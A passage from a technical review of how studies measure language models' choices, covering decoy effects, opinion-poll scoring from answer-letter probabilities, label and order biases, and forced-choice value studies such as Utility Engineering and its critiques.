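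FLAN-T5's score is negative for a different reason. Without a decoy, it chose the expensive target nearly every time, so adding a decoy could only lower that share. When the decoy cost even more than the target, the model sometimes chose the decoy, although it was a worse product. The comparison between base and tuned models also mixes two ways of reading answers, PMI scoring for the base models and written replies for the tuned ones. Itzhak and colleagues report that PMI scoring gave similar results for the tuned models in small trials.

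### Replications since 2025

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models and found attraction, compromise and similarity effects in all of them. It also found a repulsion effect, in which the decoy helps the competitor instead of the target. The effects persisted when the models wrote suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of making the choice. Attraction and repulsion are opposites, so the same models must respond differently to different decoys, and averaging the results could hide both effects.

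A larger comparison with people found no attraction effect in a language model. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave the model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asked it to predict that person's choices. The 501 participants and their "digital twins" chose between printers, televisions and telephone plans invented for the study, so the model could not have memorised the items. A decoy made the people significantly more likely to choose the target. The twins chose the target less often when the decoy was present, but this change was not significant (p = 0.10).

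This null result has limits. The twins chose the target much more often than the people did overall, which left less room for an increase, as with FLAN-T5. They were also imitating particular people, so the test measures how well a model predicts human inconsistency more than it measures the model's own choices.

The twins chose the target significantly less often when a third option made it the compromise. Peng and colleagues treat this as a reversed compromise effect, but Luce's rule also predicts a drop, because the new option takes a share from both of the old ones. Only the ratio of how often the twins chose each of the two original options could show whether they avoided the compromise or just had one more option to choose from.

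Jev didn't show an attraction effect either, since a label similar to the strongest wrong answer took probability from that answer. But the decoys in the hiring and phone experiments were clearly worse than the target, not just similar to it.

Newer models may no longer have some of these biases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic tests of bias, though this finding is about such tests in general, not decoys in particular. Asking a model to reason before it answers does not necessarily reduce bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of their open models to explain their reasoning first, the bias towards the first portfolio grew in three of them. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the bias switched to the second portfolio and became larger.

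## Opinion surveys and questionnaires given to language models

Opinion poll questions have no correct answers, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of the thousands of people who have answered the same questions. They then claim, for example, that the model reflects the views of liberals or of people on low incomes. These claims usually rest on the probabilities the model assigns to a few answer letters, rescaled to sum to one.

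### From answer letters to an opinion distribution

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the method that many later studies adopted in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Pew records its respondents' demographics, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

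They used letter scoring, with the answers in Pew's order and usually "Refused" at the end. Most of the answers form a scale, for example from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and a refusal has no place on it. Santurkar and colleagues therefore left "Refused" out and rescaled the rest:

D(a) = P(a | x) / (sum of P over all listed answers except "Refused")

They treated the human answers in the same way and compared the two distributions:

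alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options, excluding "Refused". W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose 40 per cent of people want the government to do more about a problem, 40 per cent want it to do the same and 20 per cent want it to do less, while a model gives these answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Turning the model's distribution into the human one requires moving a tenth of the total probability one step and another tenth two steps. W is then 0.3, and the alignment on this question is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85.

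### How refusals disappear

Three invented models would all get that score of 0.85:

| | More | The same | Less | The letter for "Refused" | Any other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P always gives a view | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Q usually picks "Refused" | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Model R usually declines in its own words | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.898 |

Rescaling the probabilities of the three views gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 every time, although Q puts 0.9 on refusing and 0.1 on the views. Santurkar and colleagues would have noticed Q because they separately report a refusal rate, the share of the letters' total probability that falls on "Refused". This rate is 90 per cent for Q. For R it is 0.002 / 0.102, or 2 per cent, even though R declines just as often, so only the option mass distinguishes R from P.

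Santurkar and colleagues checked the option mass. The listed answers other than "Refused" had a total probability of at least 30 per cent on average, and notably more in models tuned on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of model replies. They call this level reasonable and say the check is necessary to make sure that the distributions are "not just noise". But an average of 30 per cent leaves 70 per cent for other text, and the option mass could be much lower than average on sensitive questions. The companies' interfaces also returned only the 10 or 100 most probable tokens. When an answer's letter was missing, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had, so an option mass that includes such values may be too high but not too low.

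The measured refusal rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Pew's respondents refused 1.5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's three largest tuned models 2 to 4 per cent. Santurkar and colleagues remark that tuned models rarely refuse in this setting, although developers encourage them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. But a model can have a low measured rate and still refuse often, as Model R does. The other six models had rates of 13 to 21 per cent, which may not reflect reluctance to answer, because a model choosing at random among four views and "Refused" would choose "Refused" 20 per cent of the time.

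### The case for rescaling

Rescaling is still useful despite these problems. A single prompt gives a distribution over the answer options, whereas an evaluator who collects written answers needs many replies to each question. Pew's experts also chose the topics and tested the wording on people, and the human answers already exist. Leaving out refusals by both the model and people makes the two sets of answers comparable, at least when the model refuses as rarely as people do.

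A model's full distribution over the answer options can also correct a conclusion drawn from its top answers alone. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, for example on approval of Joe Biden. Its top answers make it look highly representative of Democrats. But Democrats disagree with one another, and the model's distribution shows almost none of that disagreement. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature.

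In their best-known finding, models without human feedback were closest in opinion to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table gives alignment scores for OpenAI's smallest untuned model, ada, and for text-davinci-003.

| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
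| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

The pattern within each column is as they describe. The difference between the columns is odd, because ada has the higher score for every group, including liberals. It would be surprising if a model with 350 million parameters captured Americans' opinions better than one several hundred times its size.

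### A preference for the letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The questions cover facts such as sex, age, health insurance, employment and income.

They first measured how evenly each model spread its probability, using normalised entropy:

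H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here k is the number of answers, and H is the entropy, which is 1 when all the answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer has all the probability. Among people, H varies greatly between questions. Answers split almost evenly when people are asked their sex, but nearly everyone answers "No" when asked about giving birth in the past 12 months. An untuned model had about the same H on both questions, so it was hardly responding to their content.

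To find out what it was responding to, they put the answers in every possible order while keeping the letters in place, and calculated

A-bias = P(the model chooses A, averaged over all orders) − 1/k

A model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero, since each answer is labelled A equally often. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Tuning did not remove it. The bias may arise because English sentences often begin with "A". When the researchers replaced the label B with I, another common first word, small models preferred I. Using rarer letters as labels, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the bias towards labels but increased the bias towards positions in the list.

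Averaging a model's answers over all orders of the options removes both kinds of bias. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 whichever answer it labels. On the question about giving birth, "Yes" gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, so the average is 0.5. As a survey result, this would mean that half the respondents had given birth within the past year. The untuned models' averaged answers were split nearly evenly among the options on every question, regardless of the model's size.

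Such an average shows that any preference the model had for an answer's content was too weak or inconsistent to remain once the letters cancelled out, not that the model holds a balanced view. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got much the same results when they told the openly available models to answer as if they lived in a US household. Without that instruction, it is perhaps unreasonable to expect a clearer preference on a census question, since no actual person is being described.

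The tuned models' averaged answers varied more between questions but were also closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but its distribution was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### What becomes of the conclusions about groups

A model that spreads its probability evenly across the options can still appear to represent one group better than another, solely because that group is more divided. In the example about government action, an even split has an alignment of 0.90 with a group whose answers divide 40, 40 and 20 per cent, compared with 0.85 for the model with a definite view. With a second group whose answers divide 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the even split scores only 0.63.

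Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in the Pew polls, the more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the better the models appeared to represent that group. Within their demographic categories, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly spread answers, and these are the groups that untuned models had seemed to reflect. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as poorly represented, have the least evenly spread answers. Every model's answers were also closer to an even split than to the answers of any group.

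Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the answers, and reported that their results held. The two findings are compatible because the order of the options does not affect how close a group's answers are to an even split. The ranking of the groups can therefore stay the same after shuffling, even if the model's answers do not reflect any views.

The conclusion about untuned models therefore loses most of its support. The apparent shift towards liberals is less settled. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label biases could have produced it, and the results for three large tuned Llama models fit that explanation. Before averaging, these models' alignment did not follow the evenness of the groups' answers. The paper describes the averaged result for only one of them, Llama 2 70B Chat, whose alignment then did follow evenness, as it did for the other models tested. However,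 the researchers did not repeat the opinion polls on OpenAI's models because of the cost, and text-davinci-003 put 99 per cent on a single answer under the original order, far from an even split.

### When the written answer differs from the letter

All these studies read the probabilities of the first token in the reply, but a tuned model may start with "Sure!" or an explanation of why it won't answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable option letter with the answer that six tuned models then wrote. They used 414 of the Pew questions, all about public issues, with the options in ten different orders. To sort the written answers, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies, and it was 99 per cent accurate in tests.

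In the Llama 2 chat models, the letter and the written answer differed 66.2 per cent of the time at 7 billion parameters and 13.3 per cent at 70 billion. Refusals caused part of this, but considerable disagreement remained without them. Llama2-7b-Chat refused up to 51.4 per cent of the time, counting both the listed refusal option and refusals in its own words, far above the 2 to 4 per cent for OpenAI's tuned models. The two results do not strictly conflict because the models are different, but Llama2-7b-Chat behaves much like the invented model R.

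Stricter instructions, such as asking the model to start with a single letter, reduced the disagreement in five of the six models. Showing the format by example worked badly. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", a template that Santurkar and colleagues had also used, C was the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter about 85 per cent of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

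Written answers also changed less when the options changed places, in five of the six models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, therefore give a more useful test, on the exam questions of MMLU, where refusals matter less. They measured how much a model's answers varied when the options moved, with zero meaning no variation:

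| Model | Letter and text disagree | Variation, letter | Variation, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Reading a model's written answer has no benefit when it usually matches the answer taken from the first token. When the two often differ, the written answer changes less when the options are reordered, though it still depends considerably on their order. This is partly because the first token may not be the model's chosen letter. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter was the third token. Taking the answer from that token made it slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answer.

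### Middle options and "don't know"

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when a questionnaire offers a middle option or a "don't know". Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for such effects, using 126 Pew questions with an answer scale. They sampled each model until they had 50 valid letters per question, which again amounts to dividing each option's probability by the total probability of the valid options. They dropped GPT-4 because valid answers were too hard to get from it, so the procedure also selected for models that give valid answers more readily.

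When a scale loses its middle option, people tend to move to the mild answers on either side, such as "somewhat favor" and "somewhat oppose". The mild answers also gained 12 to 26 percentage points in six of the nine models, but this is not enough to show a human-like shift. Luce's rule, under which the remaining options keep their relative probabilities, predicts a gain as well. Suppose the middle option has a probability of 0.40, the two mild answers 0.20 each and the two strong ones 0.10 each. Removing the middle and rescaling raises the mild answers from 0.40 to 0.67 in total, a gain of 27 points, even though they are still twice as likely as the strong ones. A human-like shift would have to raise the mild answers relative to the strong ones, and the reported measure does not show whether this happened because it combines only the mild answers.

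In one model, Llama 2 13B, the mild answers lost 3.5 points instead. If each option had a fixed strength, removing one could not lower the share of the others. Label bias might explain the loss, since removing the middle option from a lettered list changes the letters of the options below it.

Adding "don't know" at the end of the list avoids that difficulty, because the other options keep their letters. Some people without an opinion then choose "don't know" instead of the middle option, so the middle option's share should fall. It fell by 2 to 4 points in five models and did not change significantly in three. In GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose by 12 points, which violates regularity. The new option may not have caused that rise, because scrambling the letters inside the questions' words also moved this model's answers by about 15 points, though people read such words without difficulty.

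Leaving "Refused" out of the calculation gives the same distribution as leaving it out of the prompt only if the model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A model violates IIA if adding "don't know" changes the relative probabilities of its other answers. Similarly, when researchers ask models to compare lives or values and offer a neutral option, leaving the neutral answers out of the calculation may not give the same distribution as never offering that option.

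### High option mass, unstable answers

Later work has corrected some weaknesses of the early surveys. In October 2026, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* reported each model's option mass separately from its rescaled answers. Eleven open models read interviews with 189 people and filled in a depression questionnaire about each person, which had eight questions with four possible answers each. Combining the models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules gave 880 "raters". The people interviewed had completed the same questionnaire themselves, and 30 per cent had reached the usual threshold for further assessment.

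The table gives medians for five of the models. The AUC measures how well the ratings separate people above the threshold from those below it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Option mass | AUC | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | 0.61 | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 85% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.91 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.85 | 33% |

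The option mass was high throughout, no doubt because the prompt asked for a bare digit or letter and the reply already began with "Answer:". The rescaling therefore hid little probability outside the listed answers. But high option mass did not ensure good ratings. Qwen2.5 1.5B kept almost perfectly to the listed answers, yet it ranked people hardly better than chance.

The ratings depended on which letter stood for which answer. In one format A meant "not at all" and D "nearly every day", and in another the order was reversed. Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, or about 40 of the 189 people, and by as much as 85 points, even though the interviews and symptom descriptions were identical. Digits worked better than letters in either order.

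Conclusions about groups also varied between raters. In people's own answers, women scored slightly but not significantly higher than men. Sixteen per cent of the raters reversed the direction of this difference, and 14 per cent found a significant difference.

The models in this study judged other people rather than giving their own opinions. None had more than 21 billion parameters or reasoned before answering, and larger models may do better. The study also had questionnaires completed by the people being rated. With 40 of these, the researcher could reset each rater's threshold, which raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent and halved the disagreement between raters. Opinion surveys of models have no comparable record of what a model "really" thinks about a topic such as gun control.

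The lack of such a record also limits statistical corrections for label bias. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found varying degrees of bias in 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, generally less in larger and instruction-tuned ones. To correct it, they average each label's log-probability over about 100 questions on which each label is right equally often, then subtract that average from the label's score on all other questions. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of yes-or-no reading questions from 59 to 88 per cent.

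The correction depends on knowing that "yes" should be chosen half the time. Nobody knows this in an opinion survey, and subtracting the average could erase a real tendency to agree along with a bias toward the word itself. Borrowing a correction from questions with known answers is also risky. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 22 per cent of transfers between datasets met that standard, as did 10 per cent of those between models or between prompts.

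## Forced choices about values, with and without a neutral answer

Opinion surveys usually let a model decline to answer, even if the researcher later drops those responses. The best-known claim about models' values comes from questions that did not allow this. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this rate from the model's many choices between pairs of outcomes, where it could reply only "A" or "B".

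### From paired choices to utilities

The main experiment used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or one about an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt showed two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The researchers generally asked each question ten times in each order and pooled the answers. If a model picks the kayak nine times out of ten in one order and seven times out of ten in the other, its pooled probability of choosing the kayak is 0.8.

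They then assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is a random utility model, like the one that describes token sampling, but each outcome has its own amount of noise. If the choices fit the formula well, one ordering of the outcomes, by μ, accounts for most of them.

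Across 23 models, those with higher scores on the exam benchmark MMLU were more decisive, and utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted the rest more accurately. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions without A-or-B options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

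Translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them or changing the option labels also left GPT-4o's utilities much the same. None of these variations let the model express indifference.

### How an exchange rate magnifies a preference

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same slope a, then

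American lives per Japanese life = exp((b for Japan − b for the US) / a)

A weak preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate. In the invented example below, the gap in b is 0.46 and every outcome has a noise variance of 1, so the model chooses saving one Japanese person over saving one American 63 per cent of the time.

| Slope a | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 |
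| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 |

A small slope means that the model barely responds to the number of people saved. A rate of ten to one can come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak preference combined with a small slope. The second is a different fault, though it would also be serious in a model that advises on saving lives.

American lives rank below Chinese ones in GPT-4o's utilities, and Chinese lives rank below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. They see this as a reason to use forced choices, because the bias appears only in the overall pattern of answers.

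### Treating order effects as indifference

GPT-4o sometimes chose "A" regardless of the order of the two options. For example, when offered $3,000 or a car, it chose whichever came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B" in such cases. Pooling the answers from both orders gives each option a probability of 0.5 in these cases. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to pooled answers predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without pooling.

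An ordinary label bias would produce the same results. Suppose the label "A" adds 2 nats to the log-odds of whichever outcome carries it. The label then decides most choices between outcomes of similar value, and the content decides the rest. Pooling improves the fit whether the bias is a "strategy" for expressing indifference or just a habit that appears when the options are otherwise close in value.

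The difference matters for measuring how strong a preference is. If a model with this bias prefers the car by 1 nat, it chooses the car 95 per cent of the time when the car is "A" and 27 per cent when it is "B". Pooling the two orders gives 61 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without the bias. Pooling therefore gives the right direction but understates the strength of the preference, and exchange rates depend on both.

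### GPT-4o with a neutral point

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the missing neutral answer had shaped the finding about nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the same 11 countries as the original analysis. One version of the prompt had a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle, and the other left out the middle point. They ran every pair in both orders, three times each, and averaged the ratings for each country.

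With the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. With the four-point scale, which had no neutral option, some countries scored higher than others. The two prompts were otherwise the same, so removing the neutral option caused the change in scores.

However, the experiment differs from the original in three ways. Khan and colleagues used a rating from 1 to 4, which also measures how strong the preference is, instead of a choice between "A" and "B". They averaged the ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted curves. Finally, Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, for which "No preference" is the obvious fair answer.

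### A hidden preference or a manufactured one

The forced choice may reveal a weak preference that the neutral answer hides. If a model reports a preference only when it exceeds some threshold, a neutral answer every time shows that all its preferences between nationalities fall below that threshold, but not that they are zero. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to declare all lives equal without removing the tendency that appears when it has to choose. Such a tendency could do harm in software that must rank people without ties.

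Alternatively, the forced choice itself may create the preference. When a model has no reason to favour either person, any consistent difference between the two prompts can decide the answer, including how often a country's name appears in text about rescues. This could produce a stable ranking of countries that has nothing to do with the value of lives. Stability across languages and wordings rules out random answers, but it doesn't show whether the ranking reflects a value or a consistent association with words.

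Both readings fit the two experiments, and both imply that GPT-4o only weakly prefers one life to another when the numbers are equal. Unequal numbers would distinguish the readings better, because "No preference" would no longer be the obvious fair answer. If GPT-4o could choose between saving one Japanese person, saving five Americans and "No preference", it should save the five if it values lives equally, and the one if it values a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers but offered no neutral answer, while Khan and colleagues offered a neutral answer but did not vary the numbers.

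### Why a neutral answer is not an irrelevant alternative

GPT-4o's switch to "No preference" does not by itself violate Luce's choice axiom, which constrains only the odds between the old options. A new option can take any share of the choices. When every reply is neutral, the replies contain no information about those odds, so a test of the axiom would have to measure the small probabilities left on the other answers.

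Even a change in the odds would need careful interpretation, because adding a neutral answer changes the question from "Which do you prefer, if you must choose?" to "Do you have a preference?" Suppose that in 100 trials a model clearly favours A in 20, clearly favours B in 10 and is indifferent in 70, and that it picks the first label, A, when it is indifferent but has to choose. Without a neutral answer, it chooses A 90 times and B 10 times. With one, it chooses A 20 times, B 10 times and the neutral answer 70 times. The odds of A over B fall from 9:1 to 2:1, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), even though the model's preferences are the same. Adding a dominated portfolio, or a news topic to a list of banking requests, doesn't give a model a new way to report indifference.

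### Stated and revealed preferences

If forced choices reveal real but weak preferences, they should help predict what a model does elsewhere. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Mind the Gap*. They measured 24 models' priorities among 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, in two ways. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority. For revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions, and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two resulting value rankings.

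In some versions, the models could answer that the two options were equal or that "it depends". When the stated questions allowed this, models gave neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings. The last column below gives the rank correlation, across 16 of the models, between this match and an index of general capability.

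| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Markedly higher | 0.58 |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers in the stated questions raised the match between its stated values and its choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This supports the view that many forced answers express preferences created by the format. If the answers to near-ties had carried real information about the model's priorities, removing them should have made its choices in the dilemmas harder to predict. The result concerns abstract values, though, and may not hold for GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities.

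Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left few decisive choices for ranking their values, so the collapse in the last row does not show that models act against their stated values. The same problem can affect the stated rankings. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and a model that is neutral 95 per cent of the time makes decisive choices on the equivalent of only six. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time, but the ranking for a model just below that limit is still very unreliable.

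"Revealed" is also too strong a word here, because the models were still answering questions about imaginary situations. The dilemmas are more detailed than the abstract questions, but the choices have no consequences.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its stated values by putting its own ranking of those values into its instructions before the dilemmas. A few models, such as Gemma-3-4B, then matched their stated values somewhat better, but many, including all the Claude models, matched them less well.

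### Moral dilemmas with four options

An evaluator can also avoid forcing a choice between two extremes by adding better options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a "reframed" option to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. A compromise keeps a central aim of both sides, while a reframed option changes the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options ignored. About half the dilemmas came from film plots and half from situations that an AI system might face. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma, and the models saw the options in shuffled order.

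People and most models often chose the compromise over either original option. But how often models chose a new option depended heavily on who had written the new options. The table shows how often each group chose one of the two new options, in per cent.

| Who chose | Additions written by people | Additions written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 90.2 |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0 | 82.0 |

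Models choose the original two options more often than people do when the added options were written by humans, but much less often than people do when GPT-5 wrote them. The two sets of added options belong to different dilemmas, which might explain part of this gap. But people's choices hardly differed between the sets, so a likely cause is that models share a preference for the way models write. Other companies' models showed nearly as large a gap as GPT-5 did.

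Choi and colleagues report that models agree with people more when people choose an addition than when they choose an original option, but relative to chance, agreement was no stronger on the additions. When the human majority chose an addition, the average model also chose one in 69 per cent of the film-based dilemmas and 65 per cent of the AI ones. When the majority chose an original option, the average model also chose an original option 50 per cent of the time in both sets. The models chose additions about 60 per cent of the time overall, so even if their choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have agreed with the majority about 60 per cent of the time when it chose an addition and about 40 per cent when it chose an original option.

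They also found that the values behind the choices shifted. On the film-based dilemmas, "wisdom" gained 5.8 percentage points among people and 8.4 in GPT-5, while "freedom" lost 0.8 and 7.1. These shifts can occur even if a model's preference for freedom stays the same, because the added options promote different values from the original ones and choosing them changes the totals. As with a neutral answer, adding options changes the question, so the fall in the original options' shares is no evidence against a stable ordering.

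### One ordering or several

Mazeika and colleagues treated inconsistent choices as noise around a single ordering of the outcomes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open models four sets of 50 items and asked for a forced choice on every pair. Depending on the set, the models chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice.

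The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this requirement. They then fitted a statistical model in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their overall win rates and rises with it, and simulated 1,000 data sets from that model. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even when the wording of the prompt and the order of the options were held fixed.

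They conclude that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the choices. The test is narrower than that, because it assumes the same noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own variance, and such a model can fail the condition with only one ordering:

| Item | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 |

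The formula gives A a 53 per cent chance of beating B and B a 92 per cent chance of beating C, but it gives A only a 65 per cent chance of beating C. A's utility varies so much that it often falls below that of even a poor alternative.

Unequal variances can't explain a true cycle, though, because under this formula the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles count against the single-ordering model of *Utility Engineering*, but the average shortfall does not show how common they are.

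Their alternative is that a model switches between several orderings, each consistent in itself. Three equally likely orderings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, are enough to produce a cycle, since A then beats B two times out of three, as B does C and C does A. In their mixture model, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

where πₖ is the probability of using ordering k, αₖ is the chance of a coin toss, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering.

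This model predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases. On the pedestrian dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people. The highest figures are doubtful because the model allows at most five orderings and, in tests on artificial data, reliably recovered no more than four. An estimate of 1.0 does not establish that choices follow one consistent ordering either, since Gemma 4's choices in these dilemmas failed the transitivity test.

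Several orderings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values, since they also appeared in answers to factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues interpret the pedestrian results as plural values and the city results as confusion, but the choices alone are not enough to tell plural values from confusion. They also acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like multiple orderings.

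### Making one outcome better step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. Models compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each, in both orders. A ladder passes against a given fixed outcome if the model never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one.

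Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these comparisons passed on average. The models could identify the better versions, choosing the higher step 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

The pass criterion is strict, because a ladder fails if there is a dip at any of its six upward moves. If each move had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, about 61 per cent of ladders would pass. Fitted utilities could therefore still predict most choices well. Ajayi and colleagues found that the best-fitting curve that never falls explained, on average, 93 per cent of the variation in the choice rates, so most of the movement was in the right direction.

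The pass rate is also limited because a model that gives the same answer at every step passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but showed a significant upward trend in only 58 per cent of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. An untuned version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate, 10.1 per cent, but showed a significant trend in 87 per cent. For that model alone, the researchers used probabilities rather than counts of replies. Probabilities almost never tie, so the model fails if there is even a tiny dip.

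These results do not support the claim that coherence grows with scale. The table shows the pass rates, in per cent, of three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

The middle size did best in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, reached 60.0 per cent. Reasoning before answering helped every GPT-5.4 model, but it lowered the pass rate of the tuned version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The two studies measure different things, so Mazeika and colleagues may still be right that larger models have fewer cycles among a fixed set of outcomes.

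### Exchange rates in different settings

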